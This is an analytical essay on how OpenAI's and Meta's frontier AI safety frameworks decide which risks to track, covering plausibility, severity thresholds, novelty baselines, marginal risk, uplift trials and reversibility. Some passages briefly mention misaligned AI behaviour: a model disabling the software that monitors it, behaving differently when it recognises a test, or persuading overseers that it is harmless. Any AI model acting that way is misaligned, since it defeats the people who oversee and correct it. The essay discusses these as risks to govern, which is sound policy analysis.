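Meta writes that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios" and that there may always be "unknown unknowns". It partly addresses this through its highest threshold, Critical, which can apply when a model would introduce new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot adequately characterise or bound. Meta may then continue development only once it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This is better than a fixed list of risks because staff can act before they fully understand a danger, though somebody still has to notice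 it.

A company could estimate how many hazards everyone has missed, though no method can list them. Software engineers estimate the number of undiscovered faults with a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Two groups search separately and compare their findings. If a company's staff found 20 hazards, outside experts found 15, and 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The groups would have found 25 between them, which suggests that about five remain. The estimate is reliable only if the groups work independently. If they had read the same papers and 14 hazards appeared on both lists, they would have found 21 and the estimated total would also be about 21, so the company would wrongly conclude that almost nothing was missing. A developer could run this check with experts it did not choose and publish only the totals, which would avoid describing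 any hazard to potential attackers.

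## Plausibility and severity: a causal path to a large enough harm

Once staff have found a hazard, they must decide whether it is plausible and how much damage it could do. OpenAI and Meta consider a harm plausible if staff can trace a causal pathway from something a model can do to that harm, and Meta also asks for a scenario that can be simulated. Neither company sets a minimum for how likely the pathway must be.

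### One pathway, step by step

Meta's framework includes a scenario in which a model helps attackers break into an organisation with ordinary defences, for much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. If the organisation were a group of hospitals, the pathway might run like this:

1. The model writes convincing personal emails to thousands of employees, and one of them gives away a password.
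2. The attackers enter the network with software that the hospitals' detection tools do not recognise.
3. The model maps the network and finds a route to the systems that matter.
4. The attackers lock the patient records and demand a ransom.
5. Doctors cannot see test results or prescriptions, treatment is delayed or goes wrong, and patients die.

Meta names abilities that fit the first three steps, such as producing targeted phishing messages on a massive scale and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could. The last step depends mostly on conditions at the hospitals, such as how long their systems stay down and whether the wards kept paper records. Meta acknowledges that the route to a catastrophe is "often extremely complex" and involves many things besides the model.

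The hospital attack is plausible in the companies' sense because staff can explain how each step leads to the next. They could simulate it by letting the model attack a copy of a typical hospital network. Meta says it tries to simulate pathways from end to end, but its criterion only requires scenarios along the pathway, and no test could include the deaths. The model doesn't have to be capable of the attack yet, as Meta says the outcomes on its list "need not reflect current capabilities" of its models.

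### A pathway without a probability

How often the hospital disaster would happen depends on how often groups attempt it and how often they succeed. If criminals made 100 attempts a year and 1% of them caused large-scale deaths, there would be about one disaster a year. If they made one attempt every ten years with the same success rate, there would be about one every thousand years. The pathway is the same in both cases, so both companies would have to call the risk equally plausible.

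OpenAI's severity test leaves out likelihood too. A capability area passes if a plausible threat model within it "would create severe harm", so staff judge the damage assuming the attack succeeds. Google DeepMind and Anthropic set no minimum likelihood either.

The companies have some reason to avoid numbers. Most of these disasters have never happened, so there is no record to calculate a rate from, and Meta reports "quite considerable divergence" among experts about how AI abilities will develop and when. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem with reactor accidents, but they sometimes set a figure for how unlikely an accident had to be before it could be ignored.

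Staff probably judge likelihood anyway. Those who find one step of a pathway far-fetched will tend to say there is no pathway. Plausibility then works as an unwritten probability threshold, and an outsider cannot check whether staff set it at the same level for, say, a biological attack and political manipulation.

OpenAI comes closer to stating a probability in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law. OpenAI reports there that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. The framework gives neither the estimates nor a minimum probability, and its risk tiers describe what a model can do, not how often harm would follow.

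### Harms with many causes

Manipulation is a hard case because its worst effects usually have several causes. Suppose AI-written political messages deepen mistrust in a country over several years, until a disputed election ends in violence. Economic troubles, party leaders, television and old grievances also contribute. The developer's staff could describe a possible path from the model to the violence, but they could not show that the messages caused it or were necessary for it.

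Meta's wording largely excludes a harm like this. Meta bases its thresholds on scenarios that are "potentially sufficient" to produce the catastrophic outcome, and the messages would not be sufficient. Strictly speaking, neither would the hospital attack, since well-prepared hospitals might lose few patients. But that one attack would cause nearly all the extra deaths, so investigators could count them. Meta's approach therefore favours harms with one dominant cause, which are easier to trace but not necessarily larger.

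OpenAI's wording is looser because it requires only a pathway that frontier AI enables. Its 2023 framework sketched one for persuasion, warning that a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" could dramatically affect elections. That is arguably a causal pathway, but it ends at an election result, and the severity test OpenAI adopted in 2025 measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Harms with many causes tend to fail that test because staff can describe how the model gains influence but not how that influence produces a countable loss.

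When a disease has many causes, public health researchers can study one of them by comparing groups of people. They can show that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing which smokers would have become ill anyway. A developer could similarly study a model's effect on politics by comparing places or groups with different levels of access. But it could do so only after release, and a safety framework is supposed to inform the decision to release.

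### Whether a risk should need a pathway

The best argument for requiring a pathway is that it shows evaluators what to test. In the hospital example, they could measure how many people fall for the model's emails, whether its software evades common detection tools, and how quickly it maps a network. A pathway can also supply a standard to test against. For example, one of Meta's scenarios concerns software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. If evaluators knew only that AI might cause a disaster, they would have nothing to measure, and the developer could not say at what level of ability it should stop.

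A written pathway can also mislead evaluators. If a model writes poor phishing emails, they may conclude that hospitals are safe, although attackers could buy a stolen password instead. Some useful tests also don't depend on a particular pathway. For example, whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test matters for almost every danger on the list. So developers have good reason to write pathways where they can, but less reason to exclude a risk because they can't write one.

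A risk may also be serious before anyone can describe how it would cause harm. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases neither burned nor poisoned people. Chemists first worked out in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, after factories had been producing them for decades.

A developer could reply that no rule for choosing risks would have helped in 1930, since nobody had thought of the danger. It could add that without some requirement of this kind, any fear would qualify. OpenAI also commits to further developing the threat models for its Research Categories and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible.

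This reply works for dangers that nobody has imagined. It is weaker when people can name a danger and have reason to fear it but cannot fill in every step, as with loss of control over a very capable AI system. For that risk, Meta traces the pathway only as far as the failure of its own safeguards and assumes the rest of the path to severe harm. Meta can describe several routes to that failure, such as new abilities appearing faster than staff can evaluate them, or a model disabling the software that monitors it. This seems sensible, but a company could do the same for other risks. For example, it could end a pathway at voters losing the ability to tell real news from fake, and assume that severe harm would eventually follow. Meta does not explain why it makes such an assumption only for loss of control.

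Outsiders had already complained that Meta's exclusions were hard to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's first framework 10% for how well it justified its exclusions. It listed AI research, nuclear and radiological risks, persuasion and loss of control as missing without explanation, and called on Meta to state which criterion each one failed. It also pointed out that OpenAI tracked AI research under very similar criteria.

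Meta added loss of control in April 2026, along with a scenario in which accelerating AI development outpaces the company's evaluations. It had not changed its definition of plausibility. The most likely explanation is that its staff had done enough work to write down the causal pathways.

Once OpenAI tracks a risk, it responds to uncertainty about a model's abilities with more caution. It says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. But uncertainty about how a harm would happen can keep a risk off the list. It would be more consistent to track a risk provisionally when staff can describe most of the steps to the harm and have no good reason to think the missing one is impossible.

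### How large the harm must be

The severity test has definite figures at OpenAI but not at Meta.

| Document | Deaths and injuries | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), 2023 | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
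| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 | "Large scale, devastating" effects, with no figure | No figure | Not stated |

OpenAI has kept the financial figure it set in 2023 but replaced "many individuals" with "thousands". It says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". The lower figures in the Frontier Governance Framework reflect legal requirements, and OpenAI notes there that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

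The gap between the two thresholds is much wider for money than for deaths. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework requires 40 times as many deaths as the Frontier Governance Framework and 200 times as much money. The Frontier Governance Framework equates 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death, while the Preparedness Framework's rate is $100 million per death. It is therefore especially hard for a mainly financial harm to meet OpenAI's own definition of severe.

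OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk as "including" harms of the size it specifies, so smaller or more scattered harms could also qualify. Its entry for harmful manipulation mentions election interference and damage to democratic processes, but not deaths or dollar amounts.

The outcomes on Meta's list suggest a lower bar than OpenAI's, although the word "devastating" suggests one just as high. Meta includes the spread of "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons, and its network scenario covers the theft of one company's most important intellectual property. Such a theft might cost the company billions of dollars, but hardly hundreds of billions. Because Meta sets no figure, its staff don't have to pretend to know the size of a harm that has never happened. But they could also reject a risk as not quite devastating, and nobody outside the company could show they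 were wrong.

### Adding up many small losses

Even with a dollar threshold, a developer must decide which losses to add together. If criminals used a model to run scams that took $2,000 from each of 20 million people in a year, the total loss would be $40 billion. If 100 gangs shared the victims equally, each gang would take $400 million. No single incident would reach the $1 billion threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework, although the total would be 40 times as large.

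OpenAI could reach a different answer by treating all the scams as one incident because every gang used the same model. Its definition leaves unclear where one incident ends and the next begins.

The Preparedness Framework does not mention incidents, so OpenAI's staff could add up the losses, but $40 billion is only a fifth of $200 billion. The scams would reach $200 billion if they continued at the same rate for five years, or if they had 100 million victims in one year. OpenAI specifies no period, so whether the harm is severe may depend on how long a period staff decide to count. Its cybersecurity category would not cover the scams either, because a model reaches the High threshold there by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a scammer can talk somebody into sending money without doing either.

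Meta, by contrast, counts "significant financial loss" from this kind of fraud as a catastrophic outcome. Its examples include "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim before stealing their money, often through a fake investment. No single theft would be catastrophic, so Meta must be adding up losses across victims. It doesn't say how large the total must be, but $40 billion would presumably qualify. Meta's staff may have thought of this outcome partly because scammers look for victims on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta runs.

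The harm threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework can be harder to meet than the one in its Preparedness Framework, despite its lower figures, because it counts harm per incident. If a model gave bad medical advice that killed 3,000 people one at a time, the total would meet the Preparedness Framework's figure of thousands of deaths, but no single incident would come near the Frontier Governance Framework's figure of 50.

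It would make more sense to add up the harm that one capability makes possible over a fixed period, such as a year, than to count each incident separately. A developer uses its safety framework to decide whether to release a model, and that one decision would expose all 20 million victims to the scams. Counted this way, the scams would total $40 billion. Counting by incident does have advantages. Investigators can establish what happened in one event and which model was involved, and if a company with hundreds of millions of users added up small, unrelated misfortunes, the total could pass almost any threshold. Adding up harm by capability would also keep unrelated misfortunes separate.

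### Rare disasters and likely ones

Suppose one danger has a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000 people, and another has a 90% chance each year of killing 900. On average, the first would kill 50 people a year and the second 810, about 16 times as many. Under OpenAI's severity test, only the first is severe, because staff compare the size of each harm with the minimum for severe harm without multiplying it by its probability.

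OpenAI could defend its floor on three grounds. First, a disaster that kills 5,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals and governments, so the damage may be out of proportion to the number of deaths. Second, people can learn from a harm that happens nearly every year and protect themselves against it. Third, nobody can be confident about the 1% figure.

In this example, these arguments would have to be very strong to change which disaster ranks as worse. The rare disaster would be worse only if its chance were above 16%, or if each of its deaths counted about 16 times as much. The arguments are more convincing for much larger harms. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing five million people would kill 5,000 a year on average, far more than the likely disaster, and a developer should clearly track it. A floor on size alone causes trouble mostly near the floor, where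 a harm somewhat below it can be far more probable than one above it.

OpenAI already considers the "scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It could do the same when it chooses which risks to track, by also including harms below the severity floor if their expected damage is large enough. This would require only rough estimates of likelihood, which should be easiest to make for frequent harms.

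## Novelty: whether the harm was possible without AI

A harm can be plausible and severe but have little to do with AI. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and no test of an AI model would have prevented them. OpenAI and Meta exclude such harms by tracking only "net new" risks, meaning outcomes that people could not already cause without advanced AI. California's law has a related exemption for information that the public can already find elsewhere.

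### Old crimes in new hands

Taken literally, this test would remove every risk from the lists. Criminals were locking companies' files for ransom long before they had AI. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Both companies therefore add a qualifier. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people could not achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

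Aum had trained chemists and its own production plant. If a model let one person with a basic science education carry out the same kind of attack, the attack would be new because of who carried it out. Scale can also make a harm new, as it would if software kept up convincing friendships with 10,000 fraud victims at a time, when a con artist can manage perhaps a dozen.

Lowering the cost of a crime can decide whether it happens at all, even if the crime itself is unchanged. Suppose a scammer pays workers $300 to win the trust of each target, and one target in ten hands over $2,000. The scam takes in an average of $200 per target, so it loses money and nobody runs it. If a model does the work for $20, the scam makes a profit of $180 per target.

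The qualifier has no minimum. If AI made a fraud 1% cheaper, the fraud would pass the novelty test, because nobody could previously have committed it "for that cost". Read this way, the test excludes only harms that AI does not affect at all. The severity test removes trivial harms, but not large existing harms to which AI adds very little.

Meta and OpenAI both use the word "significantly" to describe how much easier AI must make an existing harm before it counts as new. Meta's cyber scenarios involve attacks at "significantly less cost and/or time" than would otherwise be feasible. OpenAI says a model reaches its High level when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and reserves Critical for new routes with "no ready precedent". So OpenAI tracks categories where AI only makes existing harms easier, and requires something like a harm that was impossible before only at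 its upper threshold. That seems sensible, because a familiar weapon in many more hands can be as deadly as an unfamiliar one. But neither company says how much cheaper or easier counts as significant, and neither framework names a risk that was left out because it was not new. A developer could make the test checkable by choosing a figure, such as a tenfold fall in cost.

### Which world to compare with

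To decide whether AI makes a harm newly possible, staff need a counterfactual baseline, an assumption about what people could do without the model. The companies use several baselines, sometimes within one document.

| Document and purpose | What people are assumed to have |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, net new test | Existing tools, for example those of 2021, without frontier AI |
| OpenAI, High threshold in biology | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
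| OpenAI, High threshold in AI self-improvement | What its own researchers had in 2024 |
| Meta 2025, net new test | Existing tools and resources |
| Meta 2025, cyber scenarios | Criminal services for sale on the black market |
| Meta 2026, net new test | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Meta 2026, cyber scenarios | Whatever is feasible without "Frontier AI capabilities" |
| Meta 2025 and 2026, uplift studies | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models |

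The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the baseline tools. Suppose that 4% of novices who try to make a dangerous agent succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% succeed with last year's AI models, and 12% succeed with a new model. The new model's success rate is 3 times the rate with the 2021 tools but only 1.2 times the rate with last year's models, so staff could call it alarming or unremarkable based on the same test results.

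OpenAI's fixed date has the advantage of not shifting as models improve. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a 2021 baseline excludes nearly everything that people now mean by AI. But using it also attributes other progress to AI. If better online tutorials and cheaper laboratory equipment have since raised the success rate without AI from 4% to 6%, a new model that raises it to 12% has only doubled it, while the 2021 comparison shows a tripling. The conditions of 2021 are also hard to reproduce, since nobody can give a volunteer that year's internet.

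Meta's current wording avoids the first problem by asking what people could do today without general-purpose AI. This is probably the best of the definitions in principle, but it will get harder to apply as companies build AI into search engines and laboratory software. Eventually, "today without AI" will be as hypothetical a baseline as 2021.

Meta's cyber scenarios are less clear. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an attack with the price of hiring criminals to do it. That was realistic, because attackers do buy such services, but the baseline would have fallen whenever AI made those services cheaper. The 2026 scenarios instead use a world without "Frontier AI capabilities" as the baseline, and Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing. Read strictly, that baseline still includes every rival's model. Meta presumably did not intend this, since its net new test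 excludes all general-purpose AI.

### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes the latest models changes with each new release. Suppose each new model multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.2. After five releases the chance has grown about 2.5 times (1.2⁵), from 4% to about 10%, and a sixth release raises it to about 12%, as in the example above. No single release looks large when compared with the models before it.

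If a developer required safeguards for any model that at least doubled the success rate, comparing each model with the previous one would never trigger them. Comparing each model with the original 4% would trigger them at the fourth release, when the rate reaches about 8.3%. The six releases might even come from six companies, each truthfully reporting that its model raises the success rate by only a fifth over what was already available.

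A fixed baseline also gives equally capable models from two companies the same rating, whichever is released first. If the baseline instead includes rivals' models, the first company to reach a dangerous level of capability must add safeguards, while the second can cite the first company's model as a reason not to. Companies would then have some reason to let a competitor go first.

The fixed baseline does not show how much harm withholding the sixth model would prevent. If the five earlier models remained freely available, withholding it would prevent two successes in every hundred attempts, not the eight that the fixed baseline implies. But safeguards may limit what attackers can get from the earlier models. If those models refuse enough dangerous requests that attackers succeed only 5% of the time, an unprotected new model with a 12% success rate has an uplift of 2.4 times. A company that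 wants to count rivals' models should therefore count what attackers can actually get from them, which is harder to find out than what those models could do with their safeguards off.

### Listing a risk, rating a model and answering a rival

Companies make three separate decisions by comparing a world with AI to some other world, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Comparison | What it decides | Do other AI models count as existing tools? |
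|---|---|---|
| Net new test | Whether to track a risk category at all | No, at OpenAI and (since 2026) at Meta |
| Uplift threshold | Whether one model needs safeguards | No for OpenAI's High threshold in biology; yes in Meta's uplift studies |
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Whether OpenAI may weaken safeguards it would otherwise require | Yes, if a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected |

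In the example, OpenAI would keep biological weapons on its list because AI has made success more likely than it was with 2021 tools. It would then decide whether an increase from 4% to 12% meets its High threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance", for which it gives no figure. The 10% success rate with last year's models would not affect either decision.

Novelty could matter to OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a poorly protected model, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" what happened and stays more protective than the rival.

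Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives attackers a 10% chance of success, and OpenAI's safeguards hold its own model to 5%. OpenAI could relax them until attackers had a 9% chance. It would still be more protective than the rival, and it could argue that overall risk had not risen, since a sensible attacker would use the rival's model anyway. But if the rival later fixed or withdrew its model, attackers would have a 9% chance instead of 5%. The clause has no provision for restoring the old safeguards in that case.

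The clause is safer than it may sound because it cannot start a race by itself. If every company had the same rule and followed it, none could be the first to drop its safeguards, and none could have weaker safeguards than the worst company. The clause does harm only when some developer has no such rule, which is a realistic worry.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' dangerous models and the public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The group could therefore accept weaker protection in an ordinary release decision, on grounds similar to those in the clause, and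 outsiders might never learn that a competitor's model was the deciding factor.

### The argument over marginal risk

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a dispute about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should ask how much danger such models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their method starts with a specific threat, the existing risk, and the existing defences. Researchers then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most did not establish how much risk open models added.

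Requiring evidence of novelty is hard to fault. A researcher who shows that a model can explain how a pathogen spreads has shown very little if a textbook explains it equally well. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work, since a model that refuses dangerous biology questions will sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher. If attackers can use something else, those refusals burden legitimate users without preventing harm.

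People use "marginal risk" for two comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum compares a model with tools such as search engines. A developer that compares its model with a rival's is using a much more permissive standard, and the good arguments for the first comparison do not automatically support the second.

One reason is that an equally capable model can still add risk, because it gives attackers another chance to find a gap. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 90% of malicious users and fail independently. An attacker with one model to try has a 10% chance of getting help. With two models the chance is 19%, and with five it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The true increase would be smaller, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. It would be zero only if exactly the same people could get past every model's safeguards, or if one model had no safeguards at all.

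The argument for counting rivals' models is strongest when a company has released a dangerous model's weights without effective safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights, and another company's refusals protect against little that the open model can do. Other developers then have reason to ask what their own safeguards still achieve. They have much less reason when the rival's model is protected, slightly weaker or available only to vetted customers, and they should have to show which case applies.

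### Meta's move away from "uniquely enable"

Meta's first framework went furthest towards taking rival companies' models into account. In 2025 Meta placed a model at its Critical threshold only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, by which it meant that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would have met that definition, because an attacker could have used the other one. Meta rated a model High if it gave "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario.

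In April 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" its main standard, so a model need only be a material factor in an outcome, not "an essential controlling factor". For example, if two people each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, each fire is a material cause, even though the other alone would have destroyed the house. Under the new standard, Meta's model can count as dangerous even if a criminal could have found similar help elsewhere.

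Meta still uses the phrase "uniquely enable" in part of its Critical threshold. A model is now Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned form of release. A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario.

Meta also changed what the thresholds require. The label on Critical went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label on High went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The consequences are milder, but by less than the labels suggest, because under the 2025 text staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level and could resume development once they had found adequate mitigations. The new version is probably stricter overall because it catches more models, and a model that nobody considers dangerous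 gets no safeguards.

How much stricter the new version is depends on how Meta measures a model's contribution. Both versions define an uplift study as an experiment that compares people using the new model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". In the example, Meta would measure an uplift of 1.2 times. Staff might well conclude that a model with so small an effect is not a material factor, which would bring back the reasoning that Meta removed from its threshold.

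Meta doesn't always depend on uplift studies. In cybersecurity, its first check uses fixed scores. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High until it has finished harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off alarms. A rival's release doesn't change how hard these tests are. In biology and chemistry, Meta compares scores with those of human experts where it can, which also gives a stable baseline. Rivals' releases are therefore a problem only where a study with volunteers settles the question, but for biological weapons such studies are some of the most direct evidence a developer can get.

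### What trials with novices have found

Researchers have mostly judged biological risk by giving models written tests. A high score shows that a model knows the answers, but a novice may not know what to ask or be able to carry out the advice in a laboratory. Before 2026, the few public studies of hands-on work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on the question. "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks, such as growing cells and copying pieces of DNA, that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI,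 Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all the core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, nevertheless reports a positive trend. The AI group did better on 16 of the 17 finer comparisons, although its overall advantage was not statistically significant.

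The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 times for the uplift. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed, but it cannot show whether the models had no effect or doubled the success rate. If AI had doubled it, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect.

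The trial also tested only novices. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices too, but ones with some technical background, who may be more capable than these volunteers. Skilled biologists might gain more from a model, because they can already do the bench work and would know which advice to trust. The trial did not test them, so it has little bearing on OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns experts. The models it used are also more than a year old, and no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

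*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month, gives a very different impression. Novices answered biology questions and wrote code, with no laboratory work. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio; the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On a test of long written answers in virology, novices without AI did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

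Together the two studies suggest that models in 2025 improved novices' knowledge far more than their practical success. Hands-on skill may have remained the bottleneck, as access to materials is for nuclear weapons. The laboratory trial may also have set the bar on its main measure so high that hardly anyone could reach it with or without help, which would have hidden a real benefit.

Neither study answers the question a developer would face under a baseline that includes rivals' models, because the comparison group in both had no AI models. A study that answered it would need far more participants. By the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers would need about 180 people in each group to distinguish a 12% success rate from 4%, but about 3,800 in each to distinguish 12% from 10%. An uplift study whose control group has existing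 AI models would therefore nearly always find no significant difference, even if success rates tripled over six releases. A developer could avoid this by adding a third group with no AI.

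## Speed and reversibility: whether the harm can be stopped once it starts

OpenAI and Meta require every risk on their lists to be "instantaneous or irremediable," meaning that people feel its effects at once or that those effects are "inevitable" because no feasible remedy exists. This excludes harms that are new and severe but leave people time to stop them.

### Which harms pass

A harm fails only if it has neither property.

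| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
|---|---|---|
| People feel it at once | Passes: a cyberattack cuts off a region's electricity, and engineers restore it within a week | Passes: an attacker releases nerve gas in a crowded station |
| People feel it gradually | Fails: over ten years, doctors come to rely on AI for diagnosis and lose the skill to notice its mistakes | Passes: an engineered virus spreads unnoticed for weeks, until health officials can no longer contain it |

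The power cut qualifies even though engineers can repair the grid, because patients who depend on electrical equipment could die before the power returns. Speed and irremediability matter for much the same reason, which is that nobody can act in time to prevent most of the damage. The diagnosis example does not qualify, even if it eventually kills more people than the other three, because medical schools could retrain doctors.

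Whether a harm counts as immediate depends on which event staff treat as the outcome. Read literally, the definitions count from when the outcome occurs, so people feel almost any outcome at once if staff define it as the last event in a chain. For example, people feel violence after a disputed election the day it happens, but they feel the mistrust that led to it gradually, as it builds over years. Meta seems to count from an earlier event, because it gives harms that "unfold gradually" as an example of what may fail its test. OpenAI does not say which event it means.

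"Remedy" is ambiguous too. The word "inevitable" suggests that a remedy only has to prevent further harm. If it had to undo the harm already done, every disaster that killed thousands would be irremediable, and the test would exclude little except financial losses. Suppose bad medical advice from a model kills 100 people a month. If the developer withdraws the model after ten months, 1,000 people die, which is below OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". If it takes two years, 2,400 die. Whether the harm counts as remediable or severe therefore depends on how soon the developer acts.

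Whether the harm can be stopped also depends on how the company releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights it has published, so the bad medical advice could continue indefinitely. Meta lists publishing weights as one of its forms of release. It considers the form of release when it tests a particular model, but its criterion for choosing risks does not include this factor.

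### The economics of waiting

In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that risks meeting its criteria are a priority "to prepare in advance". The case for the test is that some harms don't need such preparation. A developer pays for pre-release safeguards whether or not the harm occurs, so if people would notice the harm and could reverse it, the developer might do better to watch for it and pay for a remedy only if it appears.

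*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 economics paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. The owner can build later but cannot restore the land after building on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that preserving the land for now has extra value because the owner can still use information that arrives later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that people who treat the average outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

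The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case releasing it now is worth $10 billion to society, and a 20% chance of doing $30 billion of damage. On average, release is worth $2 billion (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so a company that looked only at the average would go ahead. But suppose waiting a year would reveal whether the model is harmful, and would reduce the value of a harmless one to $8 billion. Waiting is then worth $6.4 billion on average (0.8 × 8), because the company would never release a harmful model.

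If the developer could instead notice the harm and withdraw the model after only $3 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth $7.4 billion (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3). That is more than waiting is worth, so here the developer should release the model and monitor it.

Monitoring has this value only while the company can still act on what it learns. If withdrawing the model stopped helping after six months, and the company took a year to notice the harm, release would again be worth $2 billion.

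A defender of early release could object that waiting often teaches a company very little, because some effects on society appear only when people use a model. If the year's wait revealed nothing, the company would face the same risk for a smaller gain, with an expected value of $0.4 billion (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30). It would have done better to release the model at once, even if it could not reverse the harm. This is a good argument for handling some slow harms after release, though it assumes that society can bear the loss.

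A company can sometimes learn from a limited release before committing to a wider one. Meta may first give a model to a small percentage of its users, which it calls a controlled deployment, and its published report on the model must cover what it found. A trial among 1% of users might reveal bad medical advice, but not what happens when a whole profession depends on the model.

### Remedies that people do not use

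A harm can continue for decades after a remedy is available. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health researchers were warning of lead poisoning within two years. Refiners could have stopped adding lead at any time, but manufacturers disputed the harm, and the United States did not ban leaded petrol for all road vehicles until 1996. Under the test's wording, lead poisoning from petrol was a gradual harm with a feasible remedy.

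People may also fail to act because they have come to depend on the system that causes the harm. In its list of emerging risks, Meta describes how organisations could come to rely on AI to supervise other AI. People would then lose the skill to do it themselves, until "effective human intervention may inadvertently become infeasible". Meta leaves this risk off its main list because the threat models need more work, not because the harm is slow. It therefore accepts that a harm can begin as remediable and become irremediable. Neither company says whether staff should judge a harm by how it begins or by how it could end.

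In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the purpose of the test, writing that if people can "muddle through" after a harm starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he raises a third possibility, that a harm from persuasion might be impossible to stop because the people who could stop it "would be persuaded not to". A sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks this problem would begin well below the highest level of persuasion in OpenAI's 2023 framework, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He had made the same complaint about Meta's version of the test.

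Mowshowitz's point deserves more weight the more persuasive models become. The other two obstacles need no special ability in the model, since people with money at stake also dispute the harms of ordinary products, and users also grow dependent on them. But taken too far, the objection would make every slow harm irremediable, because anyone can imagine people failing to act. People do sometimes act, as when the United States eventually removed lead from petrol.

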